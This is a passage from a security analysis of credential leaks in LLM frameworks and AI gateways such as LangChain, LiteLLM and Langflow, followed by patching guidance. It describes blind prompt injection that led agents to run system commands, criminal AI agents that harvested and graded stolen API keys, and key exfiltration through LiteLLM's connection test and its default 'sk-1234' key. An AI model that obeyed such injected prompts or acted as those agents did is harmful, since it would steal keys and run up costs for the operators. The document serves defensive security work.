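Even a perfect pattern can catch keys only in the text that the filter checks. LangChain's secret patterns cover a run's inputs, outputs, errors and metadata, but not its name, tags or attachments. Streaming events are not on the list of covered fields either, so a team that relies on these patterns should stream a fake key and check the events in the resulting trace, even if its SDK version includes the April fix.

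GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langsmith package* (2026) describes a flaw that let a web request make a server running LangSmith's tracing middleware read any file on its disk and upload it as a trace attachment. If the file contained keys, the redaction patterns would not have removed them, because they do not cover attachments. Reading the attachment still required access to the workspace, so the most likely thief would be an insider or someone with a stolen login.

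Redaction settings can also interfere with each other. According to LangChain's *mask inputs outputs*, a filter for one function's inputs or outputs takes precedence over the filters for the whole application. A developer who adds one just to shorten a trace could accidentally turn off the secret filter for that function. Redaction also has a depth limit. A developer's own patterns search only ten levels of nested data by default, while LangChain's ready-made secret patterns search 24.

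### What false positives cost

A filter that redacted anything that could be a key would also remove order numbers, file hashes and database identifiers, since these are long strings of letters and digits too. The shop's developers could then no longer tell which order the chatbot had looked up, and they might well turn the filter off. LangChain says its patterns favor precision over complete coverage, which is sensible for debugging but will let some keys through.

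Scanning source code has the same problem. Li and colleagues examined 433 skills for printed credentials, and only about one in twenty printed one. The false alarms included server addresses, public identifiers and keys that the developer had already masked. When the researchers used a language model to pick out the real leaks, 81% to 89% of the cases it selected were real. But it missed five or six of the 22 leaks, so they checked every case by hand. Checking all 3,428 cases from their scans took about two months of one person's work.

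A filter that blocks suspicious answers can also make ordinary answers less useful. Yang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper, which is designed to detect when a response reveals the system prompt. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model, the usefulness of answers to ordinary questions scored 5.57 out of 10, compared with 7.13 to 7.59 for defenses that only add text to the prompt. Its score for preventing leaks was hardly better than theirs. With the two other models in the test, it prevented leaks much better than those defenses did, but again made answers much less useful. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of normal answers, which makes them hard to separate statistically from leaks. All three models were small and already old in 2026, so the exact scores may not apply to newer ones. A filter that looks only for keys should block fewer harmless answers, because keys are easier to recognize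 than a paraphrased prompt.

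## Are attackers stealing keys from these systems?

Attackers are stealing keys from AI systems. In most publicly known thefts, they started by breaking into an exposed server rather than by manipulating model output. They found a server that required no login, tried a default password, or exploited a flaw that let them run their own code.

The evidence ranges in strength from laboratory demonstrations that a flaw can leak a key, to counts of exposed systems that an attacker could reach, to observed thefts of keys. Much of the 2026 evidence falls between the last two because it comes from honeypots, decoy servers that researchers put online to record attacks. Honeypots attract real attackers but contain only fake keys.

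### Leaks through model output

Nearly all the evidence of key leakage through output handling comes from researchers' demonstrations. PromptArmor extracted a key from Slack AI while testing it, and Legit Security did the same with GitHub Copilot Chat.

Exploitation of CVE-2025-68664, the LangChain serializer flaw, is also unconfirmed, but nobody can rule it out. CISA noted a proof of concept one day after the advisory, and that note does not cover the year that followed. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on decoys that included LangChain servers and does not mention the flaw. That omission is also weak evidence, since a decoy would reveal such an attack only if it saved and reloaded model output as a real application does.

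The closest thing to an observed case is an attack that Wiz calls blind prompt injection. Attackers sent prompts to LangChain, Flowise, Open WebUI and Node-RED servers, apparently to make an agent run a system command. The command looked up an internet address that the attackers controlled, so they could tell it had worked without seeing the agent's reply. They then had the server download more instructions. In this attack, manipulated output reached a dangerous tool, and code run this way could usually have read the server's environment variables. But the successful sessions ended with cryptocurrency-mining software, and Wiz does not report that these attackers took keys. Wiz did not capture the prompts, but inferred them from the processes that ran on the decoy servers and from published injection techniques.

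### Three break-ins that Microsoft investigated

The best evidence of real theft comes from Microsoft (2026), which investigated intrusions into three kinds of AI server: LiteLLM's proxy, which is an AI gateway; RAGFlow, which answers questions from a company's documents; and Kestra, which runs automated workflows.

| Server | Probable way in | What the attackers did about credentials |
|---|---|---|
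| LiteLLM | Two flaws that together let a stranger run commands | Copied keys from the environment and the database |
| RAGFlow | The exposed application; specific flaw unknown | Captured new model keys as users entered them |
| Kestra | A flaw that bypassed the login | Read the environment variables of other containers |

In the LiteLLM case, the attackers' program read the gateway's environment variables, picked out those whose names suggested a key or password, and sent the values to the attackers' server. One was the database password, which the attackers used to copy tables that could contain more provider keys, along with the "virtual keys" that LiteLLM issues to its own users. They also installed a cryptocurrency miner.

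The RAGFlow attackers seem to have mainly wanted keys. They added a small piece of code to the settings component. The code loaded every time RAGFlow started and sent them each new model key that a user saved. A team that noticed the theft and entered a replacement key in RAGFlow's settings would have given the attackers that key too.

Microsoft names four published flaws that might have let the RAGFlow attackers run code, but it has low confidence in any particular one. Two of the flaws involve Jinja2 templates, so an attack through either would be related to the template leaks in LLM frameworks. However, exploiting either one requires a logged-in account, so the attackers could have written the template themselves without involving a model.

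Attackers have also tried to steal keys through the software supply chain. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* describes two malicious LiteLLM releases that sent credentials to the attackers.

### What Amazon's decoys recorded

In November 2026, Moses, of Amazon, reported that criminals were running campaigns with ARTEX, an open source framework of AI agents for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Amazon runs a worldwide network of decoys called MadPot. From October 3 to November 5, some of them posed as a language model's interface, and the criminals' agents used these decoys as their model.

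An agent sends its model all the information needed to choose the next step, so Amazon received the agents' instructions, tool-use history and logged findings. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) reports that these records covered "hundreds of targets". The agents searched the internet for LiteLLM, Dify, Langflow and similar software, extracted the model keys stored there, tested them and pooled the ones that worked. The LiteLLM and Dify servers in the agents' notes were targets, not decoys that Amazon had set up.

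The agents graded a lead as level 1 and a key that completed a real request as level 2. Level 3 required something of value, such as readable data or a balance to spend. They treated keys that had been public for more than 30 days as nearly worthless, presumably because the owners would already have revoked them or other thieves would have exploited them.

The attackers mostly used simple methods. According to Digital Matters, they looked for unfinished installations that anyone could claim, management pages without a login, default passwords, and keys left in public files. They also exploited published flaws in Langflow and RAGFlow, including one of the two RAGFlow template flaws on Microsoft's list.

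Amazon's evidence comes from what the agents recorded about their targets, and those records can be wrong. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* points out that the evidence does not come from the victims. The grading makes the records a little more credible, since an agent was supposed to award level 2 only after the key had worked.

### A request that names an environment variable

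One attack on LiteLLM closely resembles the LangChain serializer flaw. LiteLLM lets an administrator write the name of an environment variable in place of a key, and it fills in the value itself. It can also test a connection to a model. Zenity's *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes requests for a test connection to the attacker's server, with LiteLLM's master key named as the credential. A vulnerable gateway would look up the master key and send it to that server. Zenity confirmed this on an old version in its lab.

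Both attacks rely on software that replaces a variable's name with its value without checking who supplied the name. The LiteLLM attack doesn't need a model because the attacker writes the request directly. It works only if the gateway has no master key or still uses the example key from LiteLLM's documentation. The attacker therefore gains little by stealing the master key, but can use the same method to fetch other keys from the gateway's environment.

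LiteLLM's maintainers had blocked a simpler version of the attack in 2024. Their check covered only the outermost level of a request, and nearly all the requests Zenity recorded had the attacker's address one level deeper. Zenity found that version 1.83.14, from April 2026, rejects these requests.

### How to read decoy counts

Zenity's decoys received 2,721 requests of this general kind from 21 internet addresses between April 7 and June 1, 2026. All but 17 of the requests used the connection test and gave the same browser name, so they probably came from one automated tool. The total is better evidence that someone built such a tool than that thousands of people used it.

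Larger totals need the same care. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports that 14 decoy model servers received 426,832 requests in four weeks. About three-quarters of the requests only checked what the server was, for example by asking for its list of models, and only about 6% of the addresses sending requests asked a model to generate anything. Still, the first malicious request arrived within five hours, so a team cannot count on an exposed server going unnoticed over a weekend.

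Amazon's decoys recorded a rise of about 800%, or ninefold, in attempted attacks on AI systems. *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026) gives the period as six months, while *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) gives it as "this year". The figure measures attempts, not successes, and a few programs that make many attempts can account for much of the rise.

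Faisal also describes an attack on a decoy that Amazon set up to offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools. One of the fake tools returned cloud credentials. An AI agent picked out that tool 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions, and within ten seconds it had tested the credentials. The server let any visitor call the tool, so the attacker did not have to trick a model into calling it.

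### Langflow

Langflow, an open source tool for building AI agents and workflows, has had some of the most serious confirmed attacks of any LLM framework. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), CISA's catalog of exploited flaws listed six in Langflow as of October 30. CISA added the most recent, CVE-2026-9198, in August. On September 1, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on CVE-2026-0768, which lets someone without an account run Python code on the server.

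IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, disclosed four more flaws on October 28:

- CVE-2026-93680 and CVE-2026-110186 both score 9.8 out of 10 and require no account. The first bypasses security restrictions, and the second allows an attacker to run code.
- CVE-2026-110193 scores 8.8. Someone with a basic account could make Langflow's assistant produce component code that runs commands on the server.
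- CVE-2026-110192 scores 6.5 and could reveal poorly protected credentials to a user with an account.

The flaw in the assistant most resembles leakage through output handling, since the harmful code can come from the assistant itself. CISA had not added the two critical flaws to its catalog by October 30, although a public attack toolkit already included a module that uses the first to list a server's tools. Only version 1.13.0 fixes the flaws. It also turns off automatic login, which signed visitors in as superusers and was on by default in version 1.12.8.

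Langflow servers typically store model keys, and an attacker who can run code on the server may be able to read them. But a catalog entry shows that attackers used a flaw, not what they took. On Wiz's Langflow decoy, one attacker installed a cryptocurrency miner in a folder named to look like part of Anthropic's Claude Code.

Attackers also move quickly. Sophos (2026) reports that they exploited a LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42208, within 36 hours and targeted the databases that contain provider keys. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that the first attempts to exploit another LiteLLM flaw came within days of its disclosure on April 10.

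### How many gateways accepted the example key

LiteLLM's setup guide uses "sk-1234" as the example master key. The master key gives full control of a gateway, including access to every provider key on it. In February 2026, Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and 294 of them (9.6%) accepted the example key.

The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) reports that 191 of the 294 gateways that accepted the example key had no master key set. Their operators had never turned authentication on, so these gateways would have accepted any value. The other 103 were using the example key. A scan for default passwords would not distinguish the two groups.

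The 9.6% applies to gateways that Shodan could find in one month. The sample excludes companies that keep LiteLLM on an internal network, which are probably more careful on average, so the share among all LiteLLM users should be lower. Some of the 294 may have been test servers with no valuable keys. The figure also predates version 1.82.0-stable, which changed how LiteLLM treats a missing master key. Wiz scanned again in August and found more than 85,000 instances, but considers most of them honeypots or test systems, so the second scan cannot show whether the problem has grown.

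As of September 9, the guide still used "sk-1234", with an instruction below it to replace the key. LiteLLM's security policy excludes attacks that depend on a missing master key, on the grounds that a missing key is a setup mistake.

### What a stolen key is worth

The simplest use of a stolen model key is to run a model for free, which security researchers call LLMjacking. In one case reported in SC Media's *'LLM hijacking' of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*, thieves used stolen Amazon keys to run sexual roleplay chatbots, and the keys' owners paid for the computing. In the ARTEX campaigns, attackers used stolen keys to run agents that searched for more keys to steal, according to *Pirater pour survivre* (Baba Aissa, 2026).

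Thieves can also sell the access. Lenhard describes a "relay market" that resells American models at a steep discount, supplied partly by stolen keys. Sellers quickly check that a key works. ai.rud.is (2026) planted canary credentials, fake keys whose use reveals a theft. On September 3, one of them appeared in a request to Amazon's model service ten seconds after a bot had collected it. The request was for one of Amazon's smallest and cheapest models, which makes sense for a test.

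The owner's loss depends on the price of the model, the account's limits and how long the theft goes unnoticed. A hypothetical thief who used $100 of model time an hour from Friday evening to Monday morning, about 60 hours, would cost the owner $6,000. A hard spending limit would cap the loss at, say, $200, but reaching it would probably take the chatbot offline. The thief's profit would be smaller than the owner's bill, because resold access is cheap.

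Attackers may also be able to get from a gateway into the rest of a company's cloud account. Wiz showed that a LiteLLM administrator could make the gateway fetch its server's temporary cloud credentials from an internal address. The Hacker News notes that nobody has reported this method being used against a real gateway. But attackers are interested in these credentials, since 14 of the requests to Zenity's decoys tried to reach the same kind of address through a different function. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) describes another case, in which intruders controlled a gateway with access to Amazon's hosted models and used it to mine cryptocurrency.

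### Why few observed leaks involve model output

For a team that runs a gateway on the public internet, the evidence clearly supports fixing missing logins, default passwords and known code execution flaws before subtle problems with model output. These weaknesses expose every key at once, and attackers search for them automatically.

It is much harder to conclude that leaks through model output are rare. Decoys are good at attracting programs that scan the whole internet, but they have no customers, support tickets or employees. An attacker who plants instructions in a shop's ticket system is targeting that shop, so a decoy would never record the attack. Such a leak would also be hard to trace. The attack could look like an ordinary message, and the first sign might be an unexplained bill from a model provider, which looks the same however the thief got the key.

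Attackers may not need model output yet. Getting a model to produce a dictionary in exactly the right form is more work than trying "sk-1234" on a few thousand servers. If operators fix the easy problems, the harder methods will become more attractive. The blind prompt injections in Wiz's data suggest that some attackers are already trying them.

The order of work is also different for an application like the shop's chatbot. Even if its administration pages are private and its passwords are strong, it has to accept messages from strangers, and those messages go straight to the model.

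## Why does security maintenance lag mature software?

No study has established that security maintenance in LLM application frameworks lags mature software in general. LangChain's maintainers fixed the serializer flaw 19 days after hearing about it, which compares well with older projects. Older projects also release incomplete fixes. The case for a lag is stronger for choices maintainers made before anyone reported a flaw. In 2025, LangChain's loader still looked up environment variables by default, although Python's maintainers had warned developers about loading untrusted objects since at least 2003.

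### Five measures of maintenance

A project can do one part of maintenance well and another badly, so a claim about a lag has to specify the part.

| Measure | What to count | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Time from report to fix | Days from the first report to a release with the patch | Leaving out flaws that still have no fix |
| Repeat flaws | Fixes that leave another path open, and new flaws of a kind the project had already patched | One thorough audit can produce many related reports in a week |
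| Safety of defaults | What the software permits if a developer changes no settings | Older functions may keep an older, looser default |
| Supported versions | Which older release lines receive the fix | The older line may get a narrower fix |
| Time until users upgrade | Days from the fixed release to its installation | Download counts include automated installs |

How long a flaw went unnoticed, which people also cite, mostly reflects how hard anyone looked for it. The missing escape in LangChain survived for about two and a half years in what Cyata calls one of the most scrutinized AI frameworks. That is shorter than the median of 39 months between a flaw's introduction and its disclosure in Python packages generally, a figure that *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites from earlier research.

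Liu and colleagues also calculated that flaws in packages used by 52 open source language models went undiscovered for a median of 56.2 months, and concluded that flaws are found more slowly in the LLM ecosystem. This is a poor test of frameworks because three packages, TensorFlow, Django and Ansible, supplied 632 of the 890 flaws. Django is for building websites and Ansible is for managing servers, and both are much older than today's language models. LangChain first appeared in late 2022, so in 2025 it could not have contained a flaw 56 months old. Its short history also makes its own figure of two and a half years look better than it should, because it has no very old flaws to find.

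### Time from report to fix

The typical time to fix a flaw in ordinary software varies widely with the kind of project. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites earlier figures for Python packages and for packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, November 2026) adds figures for Google's Chrome browser and for the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days to fix the flaws it reports.

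| Software | Median time from report to fix | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| npm packages | 11 days | 369 reports |
| LangChain's serializer flaw | 19 days | One report |
| Chrome | 36 to 45 days in 2026 | Reports from outside the company |
| Python packages | Two months | The 41% of flaws that maintainers fixed after public disclosure |
| Products in the Zero Day Initiative | 96 to 119 days, depending on the year | Fixed cases in a sample of 1,417 advisories from 2016 to 2026 |

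The 19-day figure counts up to the date in the CVE record, while Cyata's timeline gives 20 days. LangChain also had a patch ready when it disclosed the flaw. By contrast, *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which more than half of the flaws in Python packages had no fix when they became public.

However, one quick fix does not show that LangChain usually fixes flaws quickly. Its maintainers had strong reasons to hurry, because the flaw was critical and a security company had worked out in detail how to exploit it. LangChain was slower to fix an earlier flaw, which still let its calculator run arbitrary code more than seven months after a user first reported the problem.

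LangChain has also supported older versions fairly well. Its December 2025 and May 2026 patches covered both the 0.3 and 1.x lines of langchain-core, so teams on the older line could stay there. LangGraph's users had a harder choice because the November 2025 and February 2026 fixes came in new major versions of langgraph-checkpoint, 3.0.0 and 4.0.0, and a major version usually means that some existing code may stop working.

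### Fixes that miss a path

LangChain and LangGraph both had to correct earlier security fixes, but this is common. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied 529 flaws in 75 LLM projects. Of the 300 flaws with fixes, 24 (8%) had an ineffective fix, and those fixes led to 34 further flaws. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of ordinary software in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. The two studies may not define failure in the same way, and fixes in obscure projects may be untested. Still, these figures are no evidence that fixes fail much more often in LLM projects.

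One of the 24 was in LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to documents. One of its components ran Python code written by a model. The maintainers tried to stop attacks by restricting code with certain patterns, such as underscores in names, but an attacker could get around this by writing code without underscores.

In *Beyond the Patch*, Garware (2026) reproduced a similar failure in PraisonAI, another agent framework. Several parts of PraisonAI could load a tool's code from a local file. Its maintainers made this loading optional in two of them but missed a third, which handled templates. In version 4.6.31, Garware's copy of the original attack no longer worked, but a harmless test file still ran when loaded through the template component. Version 4.6.32 closed that path too.

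Garware argues that agent frameworks are especially prone to incomplete fixes because several pieces of code often lead to the same sensitive operation. That is plausible, but operating systems have the same trait, and Garware cites a study that catalogued thousands of incomplete fixes in the Linux kernel. Garware's five other tests, on flaws in Langroid, Agno and CrewAI, found no remaining violations in the patched versions. The sample was small and hand-picked, so it cannot show how common incomplete fixes are.

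### Why repeat flaws come 11 days apart

Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *x.js*. They collected npm advisories for four types of flaw and counted repeats, meaning new advisories for a type of flaw that the same package had already patched. Repeats made up at most 10% of advisories in each year through 2024, then 45% (125 of 278) in 2026. The median time between a repeat and the previous advisory was 11 days for AI agents and tools, compared with 2.8 years for other libraries.

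One AI agent, openclaw, had 50 repeats in 2026 and may account for most of the 61 in the AI group, so these figures don't establish that developers of AI tools make the same mistake every two weeks. A year-old package also cannot have a gap of 2.8 years, however careful its maintainers are.

The long gaps in older libraries are just as hard to interpret. Of the 25 repeats that came more than a year after the previous advisory, 20 appeared between February and May 2026. Afonso and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted audits may have checked old code at that time. If so, the 2.8-year figure mostly reflects when the audits took place. Even established packages can have bursts of advisories. Handlebars, a template library, and vm2, a sandbox, each had five within four days.

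Afonso and colleagues did not study deserialization flaws, so their results do not cover flaws like LangChain's. But they found more evidence of bad fixes in popular packages. In 94 cases, their test attack still worked on the version the advisory listed as patched. Some of those advisories may name the wrong version, but two packages were still exploitable in their latest releases, one with more than 980,000 weekly downloads and the other with more than 500,000.

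### What pickle and PyYAML changed

Python developers faced LangChain's basic problem, loading objects from untrusted data, long before LangChain existed. Loading data in Python's pickle format can run code because the data can specify functions for the loader to call.

Python 2.2 had a feature meant to keep pickle from loading unsafe classes. The maintainers removed it in version 2.3, in 2003. They explained in the release notes that nobody had ever audited the feature, and warned developers not to load untrusted pickles in any version of Python. They have kept pickle's basic design since. Its documentation has a prominent warning and shows how to restrict which classes the loader accepts, but developers have to write that restriction themselves.

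The warning did not stop people from loading untrusted pickles. Wang, Zhao and colleagues attribute 28 of the 529 flaws they examined to unsafe deserialization of model files, often in pickle-based formats. Liu and colleagues describe a critical flaw in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, that allowed code execution through a loading method previously considered safe.

PyYAML, a Python library for reading YAML configuration files, eventually changed its defaults. Its load() function could build almost any Python object from the first release in 2006. A restricted function, safe_load(), was also available, but load() had the more obvious name. The maintainers changed this in stages:

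- In March 2019, version 5.1 began warning developers who called load() without choosing a loader. It also switched them to a new default, FullLoader, which was supposed to prevent code execution.
- In March 2020, version 5.3.1 fixed CVE-2020-1747, a way to run code despite FullLoader. The patch rejected certain attribute names in the data.
- In January 2021, version 5.4 fixed CVE-2020-14343, which got around that patch. This time, the maintainers moved the features for building arbitrary objects out of FullLoader and into one called UnsafeLoader.
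- In October 2021, version 6.0 made developers choose a loader every time they call load().

*VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites CVE-2020-14343 in PyYAML as an incomplete fix with real consequences, alongside others in Django and the image library Pillow. PyYAML's first patch checked for the form of a known attack, much as LlamaIndex's did. The second patch removed the dangerous ability from the loader most people were using.

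PyYAML took about 13 years to start warning developers about the default and 15 to require a choice. It took ten months to repair its incomplete fix, while LangChain took less than five to repair its own. LangChain also turned off the environment lookup within weeks of Cyata's report, and its plan to make developers specify the permitted objects resembles what PyYAML did in version 6.0. On this record, LangChain's maintainers have responded faster than PyYAML's. But they could have learned from PyYAML's example when they wrote the loader, and they still chose defaults that they later had to tighten.

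### Convenient defaults

Convenience probably explains those defaults. With the environment lookup on, a developer could save a configured model, load it on another machine and run it without extra code. A stricter loader would have produced an error, and many beginners would have blamed the framework.

Defaults also become harder for maintainers to change once people rely on them. LangChain, for example, had to undo its Jinja2 restriction after existing templates broke. LangGraph's optional strict mode and Langflow's former automatic login make it plausible that convenience also contributes to the lag, but PyYAML's history shows that convenience affects older projects just as much.

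### Frequent changes and many packages

LangChain changes quickly, which makes upgrading harder. *What a diff makes* (2025) describes it as under "almost constant change", with more than 300 published versions in its code history. LangChain began as a single library and then split into many packages, so developers had to change their import statements.

*An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined developers' discussions of ten frameworks and found that version conflicts and similar problems affected more than 23% of projects. It also found that LangChain and Microsoft's AutoGen were the hardest to maintain. *SelfHeal* (2026), a study of how developers repair AI agents, found that they fixed LangChain code mainly by changing versions and updating references.

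Once the chatbot works, the shop's developer might reasonably pin every package at its current version and leave it there. A security patch released a year later may then come with a year of other changes. These studies show that upgrading is troublesome, but none measured whether this delays security updates, so the delay is an inference.

Splitting a framework into packages also makes security maintenance harder, because a team has to know which package contains the flaw. LangChain's JavaScript advisory listed four fixed versions for a single flaw, two for the core package and two for the main one. Cyata therefore advises teams to check which version of langchain-core is installed in production. Splitting can also help, because a team can patch one small package and leave the rest alone.

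Liu and colleagues found that packages used by LLM projects had a median of 155 versions, compared with 40 for Python packages in general. More versions could mean more confusion, or that maintainers release fixes often. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) traced the dependencies of 3,859 applications and found 8,862 libraries, 2,773 of which were there only because another library needed them. The shop's developer might never have heard of such a library, and so could miss a patch for it. But the study did not compare these applications with ordinary ones, which also have deep chains of dependencies.

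### How quickly users upgrade

The best available numbers on security maintenance by users come from the model repositories that Liu and colleagues studied. When developers updated a vulnerable package, they did so a median of 11 days after the fixed version came out, although one took 502 days. The median overstates their diligence, because only nine of the 52 repositories had any security-related changes. Of the 33 that listed required packages, 25 permitted at least one vulnerable version.

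Ordinary software has the same problem. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which a patch for programs on company computers could take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. They also cite a study of automated security updates, in which projects accepted 65% of the proposed changes and only 3% broke the build, yet most projects kept outdated packages. No comparable figures exist for LangChain's users, so it is unknown whether they update more slowly.

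### Unclear trust boundaries

A trust boundary is the point where outside data enters a part of the program that assumes its data is safe. In an ordinary web application, developers know that data from a public form comes from outside. Cyata began its research by asking where these boundaries lie in AI applications and whether developers know. The serializer flaw suggests that even LangChain's maintainers were unsure, since their own streaming and chat history features passed untrusted data to the loader.

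Failure to check a model's output is the most distinctive of the proposed causes, but it explains only a small share of known flaws. Shifat and colleagues examined 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned LLM-related software and found no new type of programming error. Code injection appeared 24 times, and unsafe deserialization and command injection 22 times each. In Wang, Zhao and colleagues' sample, which ends in October 2024, only 24 of 529 flaws (4.5%) arose from unchecked model output.

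The true share could be higher. Shifat and colleagues point out that GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a model is involved, so researchers must infer this from the description. According to *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), earlier studies typically counted ordinary flaws together with those that depend on a model.

### Old code that stays in use

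LangChain's maintainers introduced a replacement for the flawed streaming interface in the 0.2 releases but did not deprecate the old one until version 1.3. The documentation favored the newer features, but developers with working chatbots had no reason to reread it.

An earlier warning might have helped only a little. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites research in which Java developers largely ignored such warnings and never updated most of their uses of deprecated features. Other studies found similar patterns in Python libraries, Android and npm. Leaving old code in place is therefore a cause of exposure, but there is no evidence that LLM developers do it more than other developers. Maintainers can control whether the old code keeps its dangerous capabilities while people still use it.

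### What the bounty suggests about scrutiny

LangChain paid Cyata's researcher $4,000 for the serializer flaw. According to Huntr, this was the project's largest award, and no earlier one had exceeded $125. The researcher found that previous work had focused on LangChain's tools and integrations, with very few findings in the core library.

A bounty of $125 would pay for perhaps an hour or two of a security specialist's time, and Cyata's researcher spent much longer on the loader. Low rewards may therefore have steered people toward flaws that were quicker to find. But awards depend on what people report, so small payments could also mean that the earlier reports were minor. Cyata also gets publicity from the discovery, so the bounty may not have been the main motive. Many volunteer-run libraries offer no bounties.

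More people were looking at this code within a few months. GitHub's May 2026 advisory credits five people with finding the problem in the old features, or a similar one, and two more with reporting the escaping bypass. The higher award might have attracted some of them, but so might the publicity around the December flaw or better AI tools for finding bugs.

### The rise in disclosed flaws in 2026

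More people were finding software flaws in 2026. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Records increased for every type of flaw and at about two-thirds of the largest organizations that issue them. The share rated high or critical also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026.

The number of LangChain and LangGraph flaws in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of poor maintenance, since even a project that had not changed would probably have received more reports. AI tools probably explain much of the increase, but the records don't show how much, because only 2.4% to 2.8% of them in each quarter name an AI system as the finder and most name no tool at all.

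The time to fix a flaw has barely changed. At the Zero Day Initiative, the yearly median stayed between 96 and 119 days throughout the period. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but that quarter covered only six weeks and 28 fixed cases. Attacks have not sped up noticeably either. For flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of the CVE record, the median delay was two to five days every year since 2022.

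These averages leave out the flaws that nobody fixed. When programs sent large batches of reports to maintainers outside their own organization, the maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of them. Programs that selected their reports more carefully had 58% to 94% fixed. The programs also differed in the software they tested and the quality of their findings, so selection may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a framework with a small security team could soon have more reports than it can check. Lbath and colleagues do not break their results down by LLM framework, so it is unknown whether this has already happened to LangChain.

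### What a fair comparison would need

None of the 2025 and 2026 studies compares LLM frameworks with similar projects of other kinds. A study that did would need:

1. Pairs of projects in the same language with similar ages, sizes and numbers of downloads, so that LangChain is not judged against a library that is 20 years old.
2. The dates when each flaw entered the code, when someone reported it, and when the maintainers fixed and disclosed it. Flaws without a fix would have to stay in the sample.
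3. A test of every fix that tries other routes to the same effect as well as the original attack.
4. The number of installations of each version in the months after a fix, with automated installs removed as far as possible.
5. Some measure of scrutiny, such as the number of people reporting flaws and the size of the bounties.
6. A label for each flaw that records whether a model's output can trigger it.

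Much of this information is already public. A project's code history shows when a flaw first appeared, and package registries count downloads by version. The date of the first report is harder to get. Usually only the reporter, the maintainers and the bounty platform know it, unless one of them publishes a timeline, as Cyata did.

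## How should a team patch, and how can it tell that the fix works?

A team should find every installed copy of the affected package, upgrade it, and replace any interfaces that LangChain has deprecated. If the upgrade must wait, accepting only input in a fixed format reduces the risk. To check that the fix works in its own application, the team needs a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one. A clean result from a vulnerability scanner is weaker evidence, because a scanner only compares version numbers with a list, and the lists for LangChain have had gaps.

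### Find the installed versions

The shop's developer probably installed `langchain`, which brought in `langchain-core` as a dependency. A file that lists the requested packages may not mention the vulnerable one, so the installed environment is the place to check. The command `python -m pip show langchain-core` prints the installed version and the packages that depend on it.

The developer has to run this command in every environment that uses LangChain, including the job that indexes old support tickets and any notebooks for evaluating the chatbot's answers. Notebooks are easy to forget, but they matter because two of the twelve flows in the December 2025 advisory load recorded runs, which is more typical of evaluation work than of a live chatbot. The developer also has to check any JavaScript components separately.

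The version on disk may also differ from the one in use. A Python process keeps the code it loaded at startup, so an upgrade takes effect only after a restart, and a container image keeps the packages it was built with. If the application logs its langchain-core version at startup, the team can check which version is running.

### Upgrade within the right release line

LangChain's maintainers backported the December fix to an older release line, so version 0.3.81 has it but the higher-numbered 1.2.4 does not. A team that checked only for "0.3.81 or later" would wrongly approve 17 vulnerable releases, from 1.0.0 to 1.2.4. Since the May 2026 flaw, the minimum version has been 0.3.85 on the older line and 1.3.3 on the newer one. LangGraph's checkpoint package and the LangSmith SDK have separate fixes, so each needs its own check.

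Some vendors make their own backports. OSV's *ROOT-APP-PYPI-CVE-2025-68664* (2026) describes one from Root, which ships a patched copy under the name rootio-langchain-core. A scanner that looks for "langchain-core" might not recognize this package. A team that uses a vendor's backport has to check the vendor's notices as well as LangChain's.

Pinning exact versions gives every environment the same code. It also lets a team wait a few days before routine updates in case a new release is malicious. Attackers have published malicious releases of packages such as LiteLLM and, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-233* (2026), gpsea. A fix for a critical flaw should not wait that long.

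### Check what the upgrade breaks

GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), a copy of the December advisory, is inconsistent about whether saved OpenAI and Anthropic models still load under the new default allowlist. LangChain's later documentation suggests they do not.

A short test on the team's own version gives a definite answer:

```python
from langchain_core.load import dumps, loads
from langchain_openai import ChatOpenAI

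saved = dumps(ChatOpenAI(model="test-model", api_key="fake-key"))
keys = {"OPENAI_API_KEY": "fake-key"}

loads(saved, secrets_map=keys, allowed_objects=[ChatOpenAI])
loads(saved, secrets_map=keys)
```

The call that names ChatOpenAI should succeed. If the last call then fails, the default allowlist excludes the class. Both calls need the fake key because the loader no longer reads keys from the environment, and a call without one could fail for that reason instead. A team whose objects no longer load should add the classes it needs to the allowlist. It should also repeat the test with objects from production, since one saved object can contain several others, and the loader probably checks each of them.

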